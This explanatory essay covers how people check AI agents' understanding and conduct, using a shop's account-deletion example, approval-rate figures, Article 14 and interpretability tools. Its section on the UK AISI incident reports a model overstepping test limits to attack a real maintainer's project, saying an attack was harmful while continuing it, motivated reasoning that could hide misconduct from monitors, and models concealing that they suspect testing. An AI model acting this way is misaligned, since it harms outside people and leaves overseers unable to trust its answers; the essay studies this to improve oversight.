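| **Activity:** work fails most where partners can't see or correct each other's actions | A shared view helped people with GPT-4.1. Coding agents did better taking turns than working at the same time, as Mediratta and colleagues found | The best supported, although *AgentRoom* found that shared files alone were not enough |
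| **Activity:** partners can succeed without the same knowledge | People and GPT-4.1 solved puzzles without a growing shared vocabulary. New teams of agents did better when they received the same written rules | True of particular successes, but shared knowledge still helps |
| **Interactive Team Cognition:** a team's interaction predicts its recovery from disruption better than a test of its members' knowledge | None of these studies tested what the partners knew beforehand and then disrupted their work | Untested for AI agents here |

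## What should the overseer of a collaborative agent check?

If coordination depends on shared understanding, overseers should check how the agent understands the task. They should have it restate the goal, agree on a plan with it before work starts, get it to ask about anything unclear and, where possible, use tools that translate its internal activity into text. If successful joint activity is enough, they should instead check the work, and whether they can see what the agent is doing, interrupt it, undo its steps and get it to change course by correcting it. Few overseers have time for all of these checks, and each kind misses errors that the other would catch.

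### Asking about the cases where two readings differ

The shop's agent could restate its job as "removing accounts that nobody uses" without revealing that it judges use by logins. A better check is to ask what it would do with particular accounts. The owner's rule and the agent's rule together divide accounts into four kinds.

| Account | Owner's rule: no orders | Agent's rule: no recent login |
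|---|---|---|
| No orders, no recent login | Remove | Remove |
| No orders, recent login | Remove | Keep |
| Orders, no recent login | Keep | Remove |
| Orders, recent login | Keep | Keep |

The first 1,000 accounts contained only the kinds in the top and bottom rows, so the owner couldn't tell from the result which rule the agent was following. But the owner could have asked, "Would you remove a customer who ordered last year and hasn't logged in since?" If the agent said yes, the owner would have known about the mismatch before it did any damage.

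But the owner can only ask that question if they think of logins, and someone who assumes that "unused" means "without orders" may never do so. It is therefore safer for the agent to supply the cases, for instance by listing the accounts it found hardest to classify and stating its rule in terms of the database's fields. The database query is better evidence still, because it determines which accounts are selected. An owner who reads the query is checking part of the work as well as the agent's understanding.

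An agreed plan can also include the number of accounts the agent expects to remove. The owner can compare this forecast with their own, and later with the result.

Klein and colleagues hold that every party to joint work is responsible for sustaining and repairing common ground. If so, an agent should share that effort, and it can do so by asking clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 500,000 occasions when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work. In 35 per cent it stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches, and in 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

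This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The agent also can't ask about a misreading it hasn't noticed. The shop's agent, for example, had a clear rule and no reason to think "unused" was vague.

### Observability, predictability and directability

The activity account has a design method to go with it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, built on the framework that Feltovich, one of their co-authors, had developed with Klein. According to the abstract of *Coactive Design*, they wanted robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines and more like team-mates who depend on one another. They set out three requirements:

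- **Observability:** each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each partner's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when deciding what to do.
- **Directability:** each partner can direct the other's behaviour and take direction in turn.

All three apply in both directions. The shop owner needs to see which accounts the agent is about to remove, and the agent needs to know whether the owner has read the list or gone to bed. Observability also covers what a partner knows, so even this approach requires some of the information that advocates of shared representations care about.

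Designers apply the requirements by breaking a job into steps and asking, for each step, who could do it, who could help, and what the helper would need to see, predict or change. The answers show the overseer where to spend time. In the shop, the agent can find the accounts by itself, but it needs the owner's help to choose the rule, so it has to display the rule where the owner can change it. The agent also has to pause before the deletion, but it can sort the list alphabetically without oversight.

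Johnson's team used the method in DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, where people directed a simulated robot through disaster-response tasks. The team came first out of 26, which shows that the method can work under pressure but not how much it contributed, since the team may also have had better programmers or operators.

Directability is the easiest of the three to overestimate, because an overseer can't tell whether a stop button works until someone presses it. An overseer can test directability early with a small, harmless correction. The shop owner might ask the agent to leave out accounts opened this month, then check that it did so in this batch and again several batches later. The later check matters because agents forget, as GPT-4.1 did with the rotated puzzle piece.

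The owner can check less when the agent's steps are reversible, because a mistake does less harm and so less confidence is enough. If losing a customer record does 99 times as much harm as a correct removal does good, the owner needs to be 99 per cent sure that a removal is correct. If the agent only hides accounts for a month, and having to restore one does four times as much harm as a correct removal does good, 80 per cent is enough.

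Most of what agents do seems to be reversible. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message), and it judged 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions overnight would still take about four that nobody could undo. The rate also differs widely between jobs. For an agent that emails customers, most of the actions that matter are sent emails, which can't be undone.

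### How much does a click show?

In Clark's terms, an agent that submits a plan for approval makes a presentation, and the person who clicks "approve" gives evidence of acceptance. The plan is evidence that the agent has understood the person, but the click is often much weaker evidence that the person has understood the plan, because a click is the same whatever the plan contains. Barbara's "no", by contrast, showed Alan that she had understood his question about the car.

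Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and gu-log (2026) concludes that approving every action by hand amounts to security theatre. Both are secondary accounts, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. If 93 per cent of the requests were acceptable, a perfectly attentive person would have approved just as many.

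An overseer needs to know how often people approve plans they should have rejected. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one plan in ten rests on a misunderstanding. A careless reader approves 98 per cent of sound plans and 90 per cent of mistaken ones. The share of approved plans that are mistaken is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.98}\approx0.093.$$

A careless reader's approval reduces the risk that a plan is mistaken only from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent. Approval from a careful reader, who approves 20 per cent of mistaken plans, reduces it to 2.2 per cent. The careless reader approves 97 per cent of all plans and the careful one 90 per cent, so an overall approval rate of 93 per cent could come from either kind of reader or someone in between. To tell them apart, an overseer could occasionally include a harmless plan with a known mistake and see whether the reader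 objects.

For many purposes, a click is enough evidence that the owner understood the plan. It is too weak when a mistake would be hard to undo or when one click covers hundreds of actions. It is also too weak when the plan repeats an ambiguous word from the request, because even a careful reader will read the word the way they expect. In these cases, the agent should ask a question that only someone who understood the plan could answer. For example, it might show the owner five accounts, including some with orders but no recent login, and ask which to keep.

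Such questions take effort, and asking them at every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, because they tire of confirming. He thinks it is better to have a second AI model judge the actions, as Claude Code's "auto mode" does. That avoids the fatigue, but the second model could easily misread the request in the same way as the first. If it also took "unused" to mean "no recent login", it would approve the list of 120.

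### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's records from late 2025 and early 2026 show how people oversee Claude Code in practice. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

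Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. If so, experienced users have arrived on their own at what the activity camp advises. But interruptions would rise even if users were no more watchful, because someone who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, and people who found the agent frustrating may have given up before they became experienced. No one recorded how many mistakes users missed.

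People's reasons for interrupting agents give some support to the view that coordination requires shared representations. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, so the agent evidently lacked something the person knew. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without knowing how the agent has understood the task.

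Some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. People understandably don't want to approve a thousand steps one by one, but complex tasks also leave more room for misreading the goal. The data cover one company's products and mostly concern software, where a person can run the program to see whether it works, whereas a shop owner can't test a deletion so easily.

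### What a good record can hide

The simulated agents with the light and the switch had perfect records until a third agent exposed the pairs whose codes didn't match. An overseer can deliberately create situations that could expose such mismatches, although this advice is an inference from toy experiments that didn't test it on people who supervise agents.

The owner could give the same written instruction to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the earlier conversation, and compare the two lists of accounts. If the lists differ, the instruction allows more than one reading. If they match, the evidence is weaker, because two copies of one model may misread the instruction in the same way. A different company's model, or a person, makes a better comparison.

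Conditions can also change while the partners stay the same. In the shop, the owner could run the agent on a small set of invented accounts covering all four rows of the table. This takes a few minutes and would have shown the difference that 1,000 real accounts didn't. It tests the agent's rule directly and requires no theory about the agent's internal representations.

A colleague who took no part in the conversation could read the agent's plan and say which accounts they expect it to remove. If the colleague and the owner disagree, the plan is unclear, though both may be wrong about what the agent will do.

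A newcomer's confusion can also be a false alarm. A stranger to the tangram game wouldn't know which figure "the ice skater" was, though the original partners understood each other. Likewise, a colleague may be confused only because the owner and the agent have a private name for something. The owner then has to decide whether anyone else will need to understand that name. If another agent or employee may take over the job, the name is a risk even if it has never caused an error.

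### When an agent's answers and actions differ

Checks on understanding usually rely on what the agent says, which can be misleading, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models' hacking skills on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The conditions were unusually permissive, since the model had internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off.

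Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. An agent on a long job periodically summarizes its earlier work because it can keep only so much text in view. The researchers took one such summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Starting from the same edited summary, they either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

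After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Anyone who checked its understanding by asking it would have concluded that it knew the limits.

An explicit instruction changed the model's behaviour when information alone had not. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This gives some support to directability, but the rate is still high for such a plain instruction, and with so few runs the true rate could be between about 3 and 31 per cent. People usually put limits in their original instructions rather than in a summary, and a model may follow them more reliably there.

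The gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models that the researchers tested. These models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depended on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. An overseer who asks one question and likes the answer has therefore learned less than they may think.

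A defender of the representation account can reply that an internal representation must guide what a system does. On that definition, Mythos 5 may not have represented the maintainer as a real person while it was working, whatever it said when questioned. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the check still fails because the overseer has only the answers to judge by.

The case is also a borderline example of miscoordination. The shop's agent would have changed its rule if the owner had explained what they wanted, but Mythos 5 received the relevant facts and carried on, which looks more like a difference in aims. Mythos 5 also had no partner to correct it during the run. So although the incident is strong evidence about one method of checking agents, it is weak evidence about why people and agents miscoordinate.

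Reading the models' written reasoning was only partly successful. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of runs with an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human developer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid grounds the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and warn that it can make misconduct harder for monitors to catch.

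As Mythos 5 got further into the task, it also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, so an answer an overseer gets at the start may be out of date a few hours later.

In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. An overseer who saw only that nothing had happened might have wrongly concluded that it was respecting the limits.

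A check on conduct exposed the original incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, which required no view about what the model believed. This gives some support to the view that coordination requires only successful joint activity, but not much, because the agents had already acted against real people by then. UK AISI concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An overseer of an ordinary agent can apply the same principle by checking what the agent has permission to do, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on anyone understanding the agent or catching it in time.

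### Reading the agent's internal activity

If an agent's answers can mislead, its internal activity might be a better guide to its understanding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates this activity into ordinary sentences. One part, the verbaliser, receives a list of numbers $h$ from inside a language model and writes a description. Another part, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers, producing $\hat h$. Training reduces the difference

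$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^{2}.$$

A description that leaves out something important should make the numbers harder to recover, so the verbaliser has an incentive to include it.

The two parts are in the same position as the agents with the light and the switch. They score well if the reconstructor can use the message, so in principle they could succeed with sentences that mislead human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. A likely reason is that both parts began as copies of a model that already used human language.

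Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. Checks on understanding are meant to find beliefs like this, which the model's answers and visible actions would not have shown.

Such tools may soon matter more. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that overseers may learn less from a model's answers and written reasoning as the model does more of its thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

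An overseer should therefore investigate further when such a tool's output suggests a problem, and keep checking when it doesn't. If the output for the shop's agent mentioned login dates, the owner would have good reason to inspect the query. If it didn't, the owner would still need the preview. Most overseers can't use these tools because they reach the agent through a company's service and have no access to the agent's internal activity, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for some open models.

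### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't specify which of the two kinds of check to use. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

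Article 14 requires the overseer to understand the system, but not the system to understand the overseer. The two don't have to hold the same concepts, and neither has to know that they agree. The article therefore requires less than Clark's common ground but more than a stop button. One provision resembles the third interpreter. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

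These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, or as safety components in certain regulated products. They would probably apply to an agent that ranks a shop's job applicants, but normally not to one that tidies its customer accounts. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and a year later to those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

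### An hour with the unused accounts

Suppose the shop owner has an hour before the agent starts on the later batch. The owner could spend ten minutes checking the agent's understanding by asking for its rule in terms of database fields and testing that rule on invented accounts of all four kinds. This would reveal the login rule at once, and the owner could correct it before the agent touched a real account.

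The owner should then run the corrected agent on the real batch without letting it remove anything. Under the right rule, the preview should contain 45 accounts. If it still contains 120, the agent has acknowledged the correction without acting on it. The total alone isn't enough, because a list of 45 could contain the wrong 45, so the owner should also open some of the accounts. If a share $w$ of a long list is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks will find at least one error is about

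$$1-(1-w)^n.$$

When most of the list is wrong, as in the original batch of 120, three checks will nearly always find an error. If only 2 per cent were wrong, three checks would find an error about 6 per cent of the time, and the owner would need 149 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Spot checks will therefore usually catch a misread rule but miss rare exceptions. The owner should also open a few accounts that the agent intends to keep, since checking the list of removals can't reveal accounts that were wrongly left off it.

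The owner should spend the rest of the hour setting limits that work while they are asleep. The agent could hide accounts for a month and have no permission to delete them. Software outside the agent could pause the job if a batch contained many more removals than expected, or any account with an order. That last rule would have stopped the original deletion even if the owner had asked no questions and the agent had never learned what "unused" meant. But whoever wrote the rule would have needed to know that orders mattered. An owner who can't yet say what would count as a wrong removal should spend more of the hour on the four kinds of account and less on the software.
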